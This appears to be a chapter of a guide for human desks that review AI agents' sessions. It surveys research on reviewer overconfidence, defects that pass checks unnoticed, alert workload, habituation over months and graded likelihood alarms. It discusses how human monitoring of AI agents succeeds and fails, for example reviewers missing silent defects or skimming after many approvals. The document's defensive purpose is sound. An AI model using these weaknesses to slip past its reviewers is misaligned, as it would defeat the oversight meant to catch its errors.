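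In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out when treating overlapping sources as independent turns a useful signal into a harmful one. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from a set of equally reliable clues, and an AI system reports the average of its own set. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. (It differs from the correlation ρ used earlier, which also depends on how many clues the person and the AI each have.) The person knows exactly how accurate her own estimate and the AI's are, and her only mistake is to treat the two as independent.

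Let τ₀ be the precision of what she knew beforehand, τ_H that of her own clues and τ_A that of the AI's report, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. If T is the sum of all three, then

expected squared error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error she would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error the overlap adds. Without the AI, her expected error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

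Suppose a reviewer is estimating how much data an agent sent outside the company. She has read ten log entries, and her general experience is worth another ten. The detector's estimate comes from five entries, four of which she has read, so λ is 0.8. If her expected error without the detector is 100, it rises to about 106 when she treats the detector's estimate as independent of her own. An ideal reviewer, who allowed for the overlap, would reduce it to just under 99. If she had read only one of the detector's five entries, she would reduce her error to about 86 even if she ignored the overlap.

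Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and some other common measures of loss, an aid's net effect always equals its value to an ideal user minus a penalty for misuse. In the example with four shared entries, the value is about 1.4 and the penalty about 7.

They also prove that a person who neglects overlap always benefits if λ is below one half, however weak the AI is. Above one half, she benefits only if τ_A exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H). With an overlap of 0.8, the detector in the example would need more than 12 entries to help the reviewer. When overlap is very high (above three quarters in this example), a person working with the AI is never the best choice, and the desk should use whichever of the two is better alone.

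These theorems assume that people make a certain kind of mistake, and the paper contains no new data on people. The threshold of one half in particular depends on the model, so a desk shouldn't use it as a rule. Amin and colleagues cite other evidence that people neglect correlation, including experiments on how people form beliefs and a study of radiologists in which AI predictions made diagnoses worse under some conditions. Elvers and Elrif's finding that person and alarm did worse together as their information overlapped is weaker support, because overlap would reduce the combined sensitivity of ideal users too.

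The same mistake can be worked out for yes/no decisions. A reviewer who thinks two graded sources are independent will weight each in proportion to its sensitivity. If their errors actually have a correlation of ρ, she achieves

d' = (d₁² + d₂²) / √(d₁² + d₂² + 2ρd₁d₂)

The previous section showed that an ideal reviewer gains nothing from an added source with a d' of 0.5 when her own d' is 1 and ρ is 0.5. If a reviewer ignores the overlap, her d' falls from 1 to 0.94. When the two sources are equally good, equal weights are correct whatever the overlap, so ignoring it does not reduce her d'. She will still be overconfident when the sources agree, and may act on too little evidence.

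### More information can raise confidence without accuracy

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who judge without an aid. Collins's *Additional information* describes a 1965 study in which Oskamp gave psychologists more and more information about a clinical case. Their accuracy soon stopped rising, but they kept growing more confident. Collins also describes a study of horse-race handicappers, who were right 17% of the time and 24% confident when they had part of the available information. When they had all 40 variables, their confidence rose to more than 30%, but their accuracy stayed the same.

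*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one, college football experts predicted the results of games without knowing which teams were playing (*More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, The Health Care Blog, 2011). Tsai and colleagues think that people fail to allow for the limits on how much information they can use. A reviewer who has read six panels may feel that she has considered all six when she based her decision on two.

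Added information can even make people less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), Hall, Ariss and Todorov gave people win records and half-time scores for professional basketball games and asked them to predict the winners. Half the participants also saw the teams' names. Across four experiments, the names made people more confident but less accurate, probably because they relied on their opinions of the teams and gave less weight to the statistics.

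In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts about a case lead people to make less use of the relevant ones. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports a similar effect. People who thought about details of a game before predicting its winner gave less weight to the information that predicted the winner. The experiments ruled out inattention and fatigue. The likely explanation is that the details were fresh in people's minds and so influenced the forecast. A long list of an agent's harmless file edits might similarly weaken a reviewer's response to the one forbidden command, though these experiments did not test anything like that.

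A good objection to applying these results to a desk is that, in several of the experiments, the researchers added items they expected to contribute little. The results therefore show what people do with nearly useless information, but give little indication of how often real information is useless. Someone who has usually found more information helpful may reasonably feel surer when she gets more. Collins also notes that people have some ability to tell valid information from invalid. The experiments therefore give a desk reason to leave out items that nobody has checked, but not a source like the permissions list, which past cases show to be informative.

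Confidence also doesn't always rise with the amount of information. Temple Law School's *Of Course Half the Information Is Enough* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to merge or stay separate. Those who read the arguments for only one side were more confident in their decision than those who read both. Confidence may depend largely on how consistent the information is. If so, adding the user's request or another reason to doubt an alert could make a reviewer less confident but more accurate.

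### Defects that reviewers miss in an agent's work

Reviewers who supervise AI agents often have to find the relevant evidence before they can weigh it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read, run and change the code, and question the agent.

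They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each attempt went wrong. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from members' bills but ignored them. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 43 failures across all the tasks break down as follows.

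| What happened | Failures |
|---|---|
| made no check beyond the required one | 6 |
| made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never had the decisive evidence. Their tests did produce it in 35 attempts, and they misread it in only 5 of those. This is fairly encouraging for added information, since a desk could run the decisive test itself and show the result. But these participants had designed their own tests and knew what they were looking for, so reviewers who find the same result among other items on a screen may well misread it more often.

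The rate at which people found the defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the average of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. Success also varied with skill, though the groups were small. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. The tasks were short, and two thirds of them began with faulty code, a far higher share than someone monitoring an automated system would see.

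People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Successful attempts also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. A desk that wants reviewers to report on their own work should probably ask how thoroughly they checked this case compared with their usual practice, and rely less on how sure they are.

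### What reduces these errors

The evidence is strongest for feedback, though still limited. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students who learned after every decision whether it was right raised their d' with the strong aid from 2.0 to 2.48, which was still slightly worse than copying the aid. With the weak aid, feedback made no difference. All the students had already practised with the aid on 80 pictures, with feedback on each, so a short training period was evidently not enough.

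Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw how their solutions had fared after the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards, mainly because they aimed their checks better and interpreted what they found better. Everyone got this feedback, however, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Their confidence did not match their success any better than before. Seeing the agent fail openly may also have helped briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent did correctly came in between. The latter group had only six people, so this evidence is weak.

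People on a monitoring desk seldom learn the truth about a case right away. They could get feedback on seeded cases, whose answers are already known, but none of these studies tested whether occasional feedback works as well as feedback on every decision.

There seems to be less evidence for telling reviewers how reliable a source is. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend telling operators how well they and the aid each perform, and training them to recognise cases that are hard for one and easy for the other. They did not test this in their experiment, but they cite a dissertation in which feedback about the reliability of information helped reduce overconfidence. Amin and colleagues suggest displays that separate what is new in an AI system's advice from what the person already knows, but they did not test this either. A label such as "this score uses only the trace you are reading" would take little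 effort to add and seems worth trying.

Some plausible remedies for overconfidence make it worse. Hu and Simmons (2023) asked people to spread their probability over all the possible outcomes when predicting sports games and other people's preferences. In ten studies, this usually increased overconfidence, apparently because the exercise reinforced what people already believed. They had expected it to reduce overconfidence, since considering every outcome ought to remind people that they could be wrong.

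A desk can also have software do some of the weighting. If the old and new detectors both produce scores, the software can combine them and show the reviewer a single score, using weights estimated from past cases to allow for overlap between the detectors. The reviewer still has to weigh that score against her own reading. When the person and the aid use the same information in the same way, Wiczorek and Meyer would give the whole task to whichever is more sensitive.

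To find out which way its reviewers err, a desk can give them seeded cases with the aid's output shown and calculate their criterion separately for cases the aid marks and cases it doesn't:

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

For the invented desk's second detector, the best distance between the two criteria is about 0.8. Suppose that reviewers stop 90% of the problem sessions and 61% of the harmless ones when the detector marks them, and 30% and 6% when it does not. Their criteria are then −0.78 and 1.04, a distance of 1.8, so they are following the marks more than twice as closely as they should. With 25 problem and 25 harmless cases in each of the marked and unmarked groups, the margin of error on that distance is at least 0.5 either way, so the test can detect an error this large but not a small one.

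## Count the time and attention it takes

Even a reviewer who would give a new panel exactly the right weight has to spend time reading it, and on a busy desk that leaves less time for other alerts. Workload is the demand a task makes on a person's time and attention, relative to what that person has available. A panel that adds almost nothing to a reviewer's workload on a quiet desk can therefore add a lot on a busy one.

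### What an extra minute per alert costs

The three reviewers on the invented desk have 1,440 minutes a day and spend 2.5 minutes on each of 575 alerts, so they have no time to spare. If a new panel takes one minute to read, each alert takes 3.5 minutes and the reviewers get through only 411 a day. If the 164 unread alerts are a random sample, the 411 include about 57 of the 80 true alerts. To keep finding 48 problems, the reviewers must recognise 84% of those 57, up from 60% before the panel. If the panel raises recognition only to 75%, their decisions improve but they find about 43 problems instead of 48.

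For any desk whose time is already full,

share they must recognise = old share × (new time per alert / old time per alert)

Here the formula gives 60% × 3.5/2.5, or 84%. If the reviewers had started above 71%, it would give more than 100%, and no improvement could make up for the extra minute.

The formula also gives the longest time a panel can take to read and still be worth showing. For a panel that raises recognition from 60% to 75%, that limit is about 37 seconds. Weak aids have to be read very quickly. Even with ideal reviewers, the yes/no aids discussed earlier would have to take less than about 9 seconds per alert at a d' of 0.5, 28 seconds at a d' of 1, and 78 seconds at a d' of 2.

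Counting wrong stops makes the comparison slightly more favorable to the panel. Unread sessions keep running, so if reviewers still misjudge 23% of the false alerts they read, they stop about 81 harmless sessions a day instead of 114. If a missed problem counts ten times as much as a wrong stop, this reduction lowers the break-even point from 84% to 78%. At 75%, adding the panel still leaves the desk worse off.

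The result depends much more on which alerts go unread. If the detector gives every alert a score and reviewers start with the highest, they leave the least suspicious ones until last. With two normal distributions and a d' of 2.5, the top 411 alerts contain about 75 of the 80 true ones. (Raising the detector's threshold until it produced only 411 alerts would have the same effect.)

| Desk | Alerts read | True alerts among them | Share recognised | Problems found |
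|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the panel | 575 | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| with the panel, random order | 411 | 57 | 75% | 43 |
| with the panel, random order | 411 | 57 | 84% | 48 |
| with the panel, highest scores first | 411 | 75 | 64% | 48 |
| with the panel, highest scores first | 411 | 75 | 75% | 56 |

When reviewers read the alerts in a good order, adding the panel helps them catch eight more problems a day instead of five fewer. But some orders are worse than random. If reviewers put off the longest traces and problems are more common in long sessions, the unread alerts will contain more than their share of problems.

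The desk could also pay for the extra reviewing time. Reading the panel for all 575 alerts takes another 575 minutes a day, the working time of about 1.2 reviewers. If reviewers then recognised 75% of the true alerts, they would find 60 problems instead of 48.

In practice reviewers may not leave any alerts unread. If their manager expects an empty queue at the end of the shift, they will probably keep to 2.5 minutes and read the panel instead of part of the trace. The panel then helps only if a minute spent reading it is more useful than the minute it takes from the trace.

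### People read optional information because it is there

In *Seeing the woods for the trees*, Dadashi, Golightly and Sharples (2017) measured how extra information affected people handling simulated railway alarms. Dadashi's *Human factors of future rail intelligent infrastructure* (2012) describes the same experiment and gives the exact averages.

The participants were 31 students who had never worked with alarms. Each did two tasks involving alarms set off by high winds. In the first, they accepted or cancelled 24 alarms by comparing the gust speed with a table of thresholds. In the second, they cleared 16 alarms by looking up the type of train and imposing the right speed restriction. One group of ten saw only the information each task required. Another ten also saw information about current conditions, such as an ice alarm at the same location. The remaining eleven saw all of this plus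 information for predicting later alarms, such as wind speeds at neighbouring weather stations or the train's route.

| Average | Only what the task required | With current conditions | With predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or cancel an alarm | 4.1 s | 5.9 s | 8.4 s |
| Errors in accepting | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| Time to clear an alarm | 3.7 s | 10.0 s | 15.9 s |
| Errors in clearing | 2.0 | 1.85 | 2.31 |

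The extra information slowed people down when they cleared alarms. The group with the most information took more than four times as long as the group with the least. People also took longer to accept alarms when they had more information, but that increase was not statistically significant.

The error figures are much harder to interpret. Dadashi and colleagues conclude that people do better when they see only information relevant to their task. In clearing, the group shown current conditions made the fewest errors and the group shown predictive information made the most. Dadashi had predicted this, reasoning that an overview helps people choose an action while forecasts distract them from it.

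But the largest gap is less than half an error, and the thesis and the article differ on which gaps are significant. Both include the gap of 0.15 between the first and second groups, but the thesis adds the gap between the first and third, and the article adds the one between the second and third. Averages of 1.85 and 2.31 are impossible if errors are whole numbers and the groups had 10 and 11 members. Dadashi calculated that the experiment needed 45 participants. So the experiment is good evidence that extra information takes time, but very weak evidence that it makes people more or less accurate.

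The time would matter more on a desk with a full queue. People who saw current conditions took 2.7 times as long to clear an alarm as people who saw the minimum, with about the same accuracy. In the same amount of time, they would correctly clear only a little over a third as many alarms.

The ice information was optional, yet all ten people in the second group considered it. One explained that "there is an option there and you just want to use it". The third group was more selective, and only one of the eleven used the train's route to predict alarms while clearing. Yet it took about six seconds longer per alarm than the second group, which suggests people can lose time on information they decide not to use.

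Dadashi chose novices because experts would probably handle such simple alarms automatically, whatever else was on the screen. Experienced reviewers may therefore lose less time than these students did. A desk should still be wary of assuming that an optional panel takes almost no time. If a panel takes a minute to use and its designer expects reviewers to open it for one alert in five, it should add an average of 12 seconds per alert, but it adds the full minute if they open it every time because it is there.

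### An earlier answer may not save any time

Information can help people decide sooner without reducing the work a decision takes. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated distillation column. For half of the faults, the screen also predicted alarms, on average about 28 seconds before they went off.

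The students took an average of 124 seconds to submit a diagnosis when they had these early warnings and 144 seconds when they didn't. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 with the warnings and 0.70 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Over 77% of the students considered the predictions helpful.

Adhitya and colleagues measured time from the start of the fault. Across the four faults they analysed, the first warning came an average of 18 seconds before the first alarm. The students therefore finished 20 seconds sooner largely because they could start about 18 seconds sooner. Those seconds could be valuable in a chemical plant, but they would give reviewers with a queue of alerts almost no extra time for the others.

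The warnings may even have harmed the weaker students. The least accurate third scored an average of 0.46 without warnings and 0.29 with them, while the most accurate third scored 0.94 either way. This is weak evidence, because Adhitya and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from these same scores, and the top group had almost no room to improve. With warnings, the weaker students also clicked to check fewer readings (3.8 per fault, compared with 5.75 without), although more of the readings they checked were relevant. They may have settled on an answer too early.

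### How many alerts one person can handle

When a desk removes false alerts, the remaining ones arrive more slowly and a larger share of them are true. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tested these two effects separately. Forty-five people watched messages from a power plant scroll up a screen and classified each as one of four target alarms or as something else. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. In spare moments, participants also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched.

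People detected targets less well when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds. The two slower rates gave similar results, and the share of targets made no significant difference. This suggests that once people have enough time for each message, slowing the messages further does not improve detection.

Each combination of rate and share had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the share. Participants also knew exactly which messages to look for, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether an alert is true. A long run of false alerts might make her less willing to believe the next one, which the experiment did not test.

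Stanton and colleagues also cite two studies in which removing alarms did not help operators. In one, by Sanquist and Fujita in 1989, a new display removed 80% of the alarms and colour-coded the rest. Operators then took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Stanton and colleagues think operators use seemingly redundant alarms to keep track of what the plant is doing, and have to search for that information without them.

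The best-known industry limits on alarms per operator are in EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and in two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) reports that, according to these publications, one operator can manage an average of at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term. The usual targets derived from them are an average of one or two alarms per ten minutes and a maximum of ten. Periods above that maximum, known as alarm floods, should take up less than 1% of the time.

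These limits come in large part from the practical experience of companies on the committees. VanCamp, who works for a maker of control systems and votes on the ISA committee, calls for more research on operators to check and improve the limits. EEMUA released a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), after VanCamp wrote, so a desk adopting a limit should take it from that edition. The evidence behind the limits is thin, but they have some official recognition. Britain's safety regulator lists the IEC standard as relevant good practice in HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*.

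Each reviewer on the invented desk receives about 24 alerts an hour, twice the industrial limit. The desk may not be overloaded, though, because its reviewers only handle alerts, while a plant operator also has to run the plant. The amount of work each alert involves also matters a great deal. Stanton and colleagues cite an experiment in which control room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute, provided they had no other tasks. That rate is 75 times the industrial limit, and they could presumably handle it because each message required far less work.

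An average can also hide the worst periods. In an example from VanCamp, a plant had 16.5 alarms an hour overall, but 100.7 an hour during alarm floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. These figures imply that floods took up about 9% of the time and produced more than half the alarms. People probably use much less of the available information during floods. Stanton and colleagues mention a 1972 study in which a skilled operator faced with seven simultaneous alarms appeared never to use more than four, and often used only one. A desk should therefore repeat the break-even calculation for its busiest hours, and may decide to hide a panel only during those hours.

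### What each measure of workload misses

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record when a reviewer opens and closes each alert. The break-even calculation also requires it. But an alert can stay open while the reviewer answers a message, and the record doesn't show how hard she was concentrating. A short time also doesn't prove that the panel helped. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the people who missed silent defects were quicker than those who fixed them, so rewarding speed would have favored the people who missed the defects.

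Another method is to give people a secondary task and tell them to do it only when the main one allows. If they do worse on the secondary task after a change to the main one, the main task has probably become more demanding. This can reveal extra effort that can't be seen in main-task performance, such as when a reviewer stays as accurate as before by concentrating harder.

The method works only if people put the main task first, and they don't always do so. Stanton and colleagues told participants to give the alarms priority at all times. When messages came every second, people detected fewer targets but did the secondary figure-matching task as well as when messages came more slowly. Anyone who looked only at the secondary task would have concluded that the faster rate was no more demanding.

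The timing of the secondary task matters too. In the railway experiment, participants looked for entries in a fault log during the 30 seconds between alarms. They did this about equally well whatever information they had, even though some of them took four times as long as others to clear an alarm. A task that people do between alarms can't measure how much attention they have left during one. Dadashi and colleagues describe the task as a measure of spare capacity, but the earlier thesis describes it only as a way to keep participants busy.

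The third common method is to ask people how demanding the work was. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire from the 1980s with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they performed. It can detect strain that doesn't show up in task times or results.

Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, used it with 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated hospital unit. Participants cared for three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor, and had other duties such as making calls and giving medicine. Half of them worked with the monitor's default settings, which raised 18 alarms. The other half worked with settings adjusted to the patient's condition, which removed seven alarms that required no action and left 11.

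| Measure | Default settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 57.6 | 52.4 |
| Share of alarms that participants addressed | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| Share of those that they addressed incorrectly | 9.5% | 2.6% |

Participants clearly felt less burdened when there were fewer alarms. The rise in the share they addressed, from 69% to 87%, is less impressive than it looks, because the number they addressed fell from about 12 of 18 to between nine and ten of 11. Eight alarms required action under each setting. If everyone had responded to all eight and to roughly half of the others, the averages would be about the same as those in the table. In that case, the adjustment would have spared people some unnecessary work but would not have helped them respond to any more of the alarms that required action.

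The fall in errors, from about 1.2 per person to about 0.25, is better evidence of a benefit, although some of the errors may have involved the alarms that the adjustment removed.

Shanmugham and colleagues also found that people who reported a higher workload addressed a smaller share of alarms (a correlation of −0.54). This doesn't show that perceived workload made people miss alarms, because the calculation combines both groups, and the default settings could have separately raised workload and lowered the share of alarms addressed.

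A questionnaire at the end of a session cannot identify which panel or which moment caused the strain. People's ratings of their own performance are also doubtful, because confidence tracked success poorly in the studies described earlier. A desk will probably do best to measure the workload by the time per case, with easy and hard alerts measured separately, and to use the questionnaire as a warning. If reviewers stay as fast and accurate with a new panel but report much more effort, they may not be able to sustain that performance for long.

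### Scrutiny can decline over months

Each of these experiments lasted a single session, but reviewers do the same job for months or years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. In each review, the person could approve the agent's proposed change, request changes or just comment.

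Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest tenth, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspected changes less after approving many without trouble.

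The rival explanation is that the agents' work improved enough to justify the trust. Their developers updated them during the period, and reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give them. If the code improved, a careful reviewer would approve more of it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality, so they cannot rule this out.

Several of the paper's checks make it less likely that approvals rose simply because the agents improved. A reviewer's approvals rose with the number of reviews they had done, but hardly at all with the date. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Experienced reviewers may still have learned to get better work out of the agents.

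Yu and colleagues rely most on the number of comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents would have inspected the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weaker than it seems, because reviewers comment largely when they find something wrong, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read every line.

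The study also shows that time can be a misleading measure of attention. The median time between an agent's proposal and the review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think most of the increase was time in a queue, because reviewers had built up a backlog or put off routine proposals, so the longer times don't necessarily mean that reviewers had become more careful.

If habituation is part of the explanation, a desk can't rely on the reading time it measures in a panel's first week. Reviewers may read the panel carefully at first and later skip it, which would reduce both the time it takes and its benefit. The desk should measure again after a few months and include seeded cases. If reviewers are quicker but still recognise the seeded problems, they have probably learned where to look. If they recognise fewer than before, they have probably stopped checking as carefully and would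 skip another panel too.

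## Show how likely an alert is to be true, and let the reviewer check the data

The reviewers on the invented desk spend 2.5 minutes on every alert because the detector shows them only whether a session's score exceeded its criterion. A session barely above the criterion looks the same to them as one far above it.

A likelihood alarm restores some of the lost detail by replacing the yes or no with several levels, each with its own precision. The simplest kind adds a second, higher criterion. Scores between the two criteria produce a "warning", and scores above both produce an "alarm".

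Suppose the invented desk sets its second criterion so that 60 of the 100 problem sessions score above it. The 575 alerts then divide into an upper group of about 200, of which 60 are true, and a lower group of about 375, of which 20 are true. Precision is 30% in the upper group and 5% in the lower, compared with 14% overall. The desk doesn't need a new detector, since the existing one already computes the score.

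Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz introduced likelihood alarms in 1988. In their experiment, people did a tracking task and also judged from a display of four numbers whether a signal was present. Alerts from a simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention among tasks and can also serve as evidence for the decision, without necessarily demanding more attention. Only four people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence for either benefit.

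A reviewer who sees that an alert belongs to the upper group can benefit in two separate ways. She can accept the alert on less evidence of her own, and she can spend longer looking for that evidence. Even if she gives the level too much or too little weight when she judges the alert, she may still gain by spending more of her time on the sessions where problems are common.

### People act on the likely alerts and dismiss the unlikely ones

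Much of the later research used a simulated chemical plant at the Technische Universität Berlin. Participants do sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checks containers of the finished product. When it flags a container, they decide whether to repair it. Correct orders earn points and wrong decisions about containers lose them, so participants have to divide their time between the two tasks.

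In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students one of three alarm systems. One was a two-stage system, which is an ordinary yes/no alarm because the green light counts as a stage. Thirty of every 100 containers were faulty, and each system flagged 68 containers. Participants had no data to check, but they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and knew the true precision of each level.

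| System | Level | Precision | Alerts | Alerts participants acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two stages | red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| three stages | red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| three stages | yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| four stages | red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| four stages | amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| four stages | yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Participants made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer again with four, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly between the systems.

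The counts in the table suggest why a fourth stage helped. Participants could only guess which alerts within a level were true, so we would expect about 35 wrong decisions with two stages, 22 with three and 18 with four. A miss and an unnecessary repair lost the same number of points, so the best policy with three stages was to repair every red container and leave every yellow one. That policy gives 17 wrong decisions, and no policy does better with four stages, so the fourth stage would not have helped someone who already followed the best policy. It helped the actual participants because they stopped guessing among the yellow alerts and dismissed nearly all of them.

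Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that people had simplified the four stages into two by treating the lower warning like a green light. If so, a yes/no alarm with a stricter threshold might work just as well. The Berlin laboratory later tested this with 60 students, and the stricter alarm did better than either graded system. Its alarms were right 69% of the time, and participants acted on all of them. Participants using it missed the fewest faults and had the highest d', even though the alarm itself missed more faults than the other systems. The four-stage system beat the original, more lenient yes/no alarm, but the three-stage system did not significantly beat it.

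This is a serious challenge to graded alarms, but it applies mainly to people who must act on an alert without looking further. A reviewer who can open the trace is able to find some of the true alerts in the lower group, and a stricter alarm would hide them from her. (Whether to withhold alerts altogether is a separate decision, which a later section covers.)

Graded alarms can also help people decide which alerts to open. In a simple flight simulation described in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008), 40 students had to keep the aircraft level and manage its fuel while an alarm system monitored the engines. Acknowledging an alarm opened more data about the engine.

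When only 10% of alarms reflected a real malfunction, people chose which alarms to acknowledge more accurately with graded alarms (0.77) than with yes/no alarms (0.51), on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The overall tendency to acknowledge alarms was almost the same in both groups (0.43 and 0.41). The graded alarms therefore led people to check the right alarms more often without making them check more overall.

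*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) tested whether alarm levels also help once people have opened the data. Sixty students controlled a simulated nuclear-plant process and diagnosed two faults, first a steam line break and then a ruptured steam generator tube. The yes/no alarm was right half the time. In the three-state version, "Alarm" was right 90% of the time and "Warning" 10%. If both faults occurred together, the first could make the indicators for the second misleading.

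For the first fault, sensitivity in choosing which alarms to open was 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Anyone who opened every "Alarm" and ignored every "Warning" would score about 0.94, so the 0.92 is less impressive than it sounds. The diagnosis results are more informative because all participants could look at the indicators. With three states, sensitivity rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second. Evidently, a likelihood level can still be useful evidence when the underlying data are hard to interpret, as long traces often are.

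### Where graded alarms did not help

In Clark and Bustamante's experiment, graded alarms made no difference when 90% of alarms were real. Accuracy was 0.50 with both systems because participants acknowledged practically every alarm, even though the levels were informative. This could also happen on a desk whose managers require the same checklist for every alert.

Ragsdale and colleagues found one combination of alarms in which a graded alarm did not help. The first fault had a yes/no alarm and the second had a graded one. When the first fault did not occur, people did no better than chance at choosing which alarms to open for the second fault. Their explanation is for the opposite combination, so the cause is unclear. The result still suggests that a desk should be careful about grading one detector's alerts but not those of a related detector.

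Colcombe found no benefit in four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic. Lower alert thresholds led to more false alarms, and people then did worse at the tracking and memory tasks they were doing at the same time. Using three alert stages instead of two did not reduce these effects. Wickens and Colcombe studied student pilots with a similar display in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Wiczorek and Manzey later objected that the alert levels in that study reflected different distances between aircraft, so they were closer to a measure of urgency than of likelihood.

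Many desks confuse how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. An alert that an agent may have deleted a database is urgent even if it is probably false. A label such as "high" could refer to either likelihood or severity, and a reviewer needs both to decide what to do. "About 3 in 10 of these are real" is a clearer way to give the likelihood, and the desk can show severity separately.

### What access to the data changes

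A graded level reduces a reviewer's uncertainty, but checking the underlying data can reduce it much more. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied such checks in four experiments with 256 students. The experiments used the same chemical plant and a yes/no alarm that caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of sound ones. Changing only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90%.

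In the first experiment, participants had no data to check. Of the 35 whose alarms were right at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This was sensible, because participants could not tell true alarms from false ones and a missed fault was no worse than a false alarm. Another 16 acted on some alarms and ignored the rest, which could not work better than ignoring them all.

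In the second experiment, 80 new participants could look at an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Looking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. When 90% were true, the most common response was to repair the container without checking.

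People made better decisions with less precise alarms. They responded correctly to 98% of alarms when precision was 10%, but to only 82% at 70% precision and 87% at 90%, because they accepted more of the precise alarms without checking them.

This accuracy reduced their output in the other task. In the groups whose alarms were right at most half the time, participants completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", and judging by the points system, that seems right for the least precise alarms. At the earlier pace of about one order every ten seconds, participants lost a little over one point in orders for each eight-second check. Before subtracting that loss, checking an alarm rather than ignoring it gained an average of 0.4 points at 10% precision, 1.2 at 30% and 2 at 50%. So checking was clearly worthwhile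 at 50%, roughly broke even at 30% and lost points at 10%.

Participants accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm when their alarms were precise, but not a 10% risk of a miss when their alarms were imprecise, although both mistakes carried the same penalty. This caution about misses may be right for a desk where a miss is much worse than a wrong stop.

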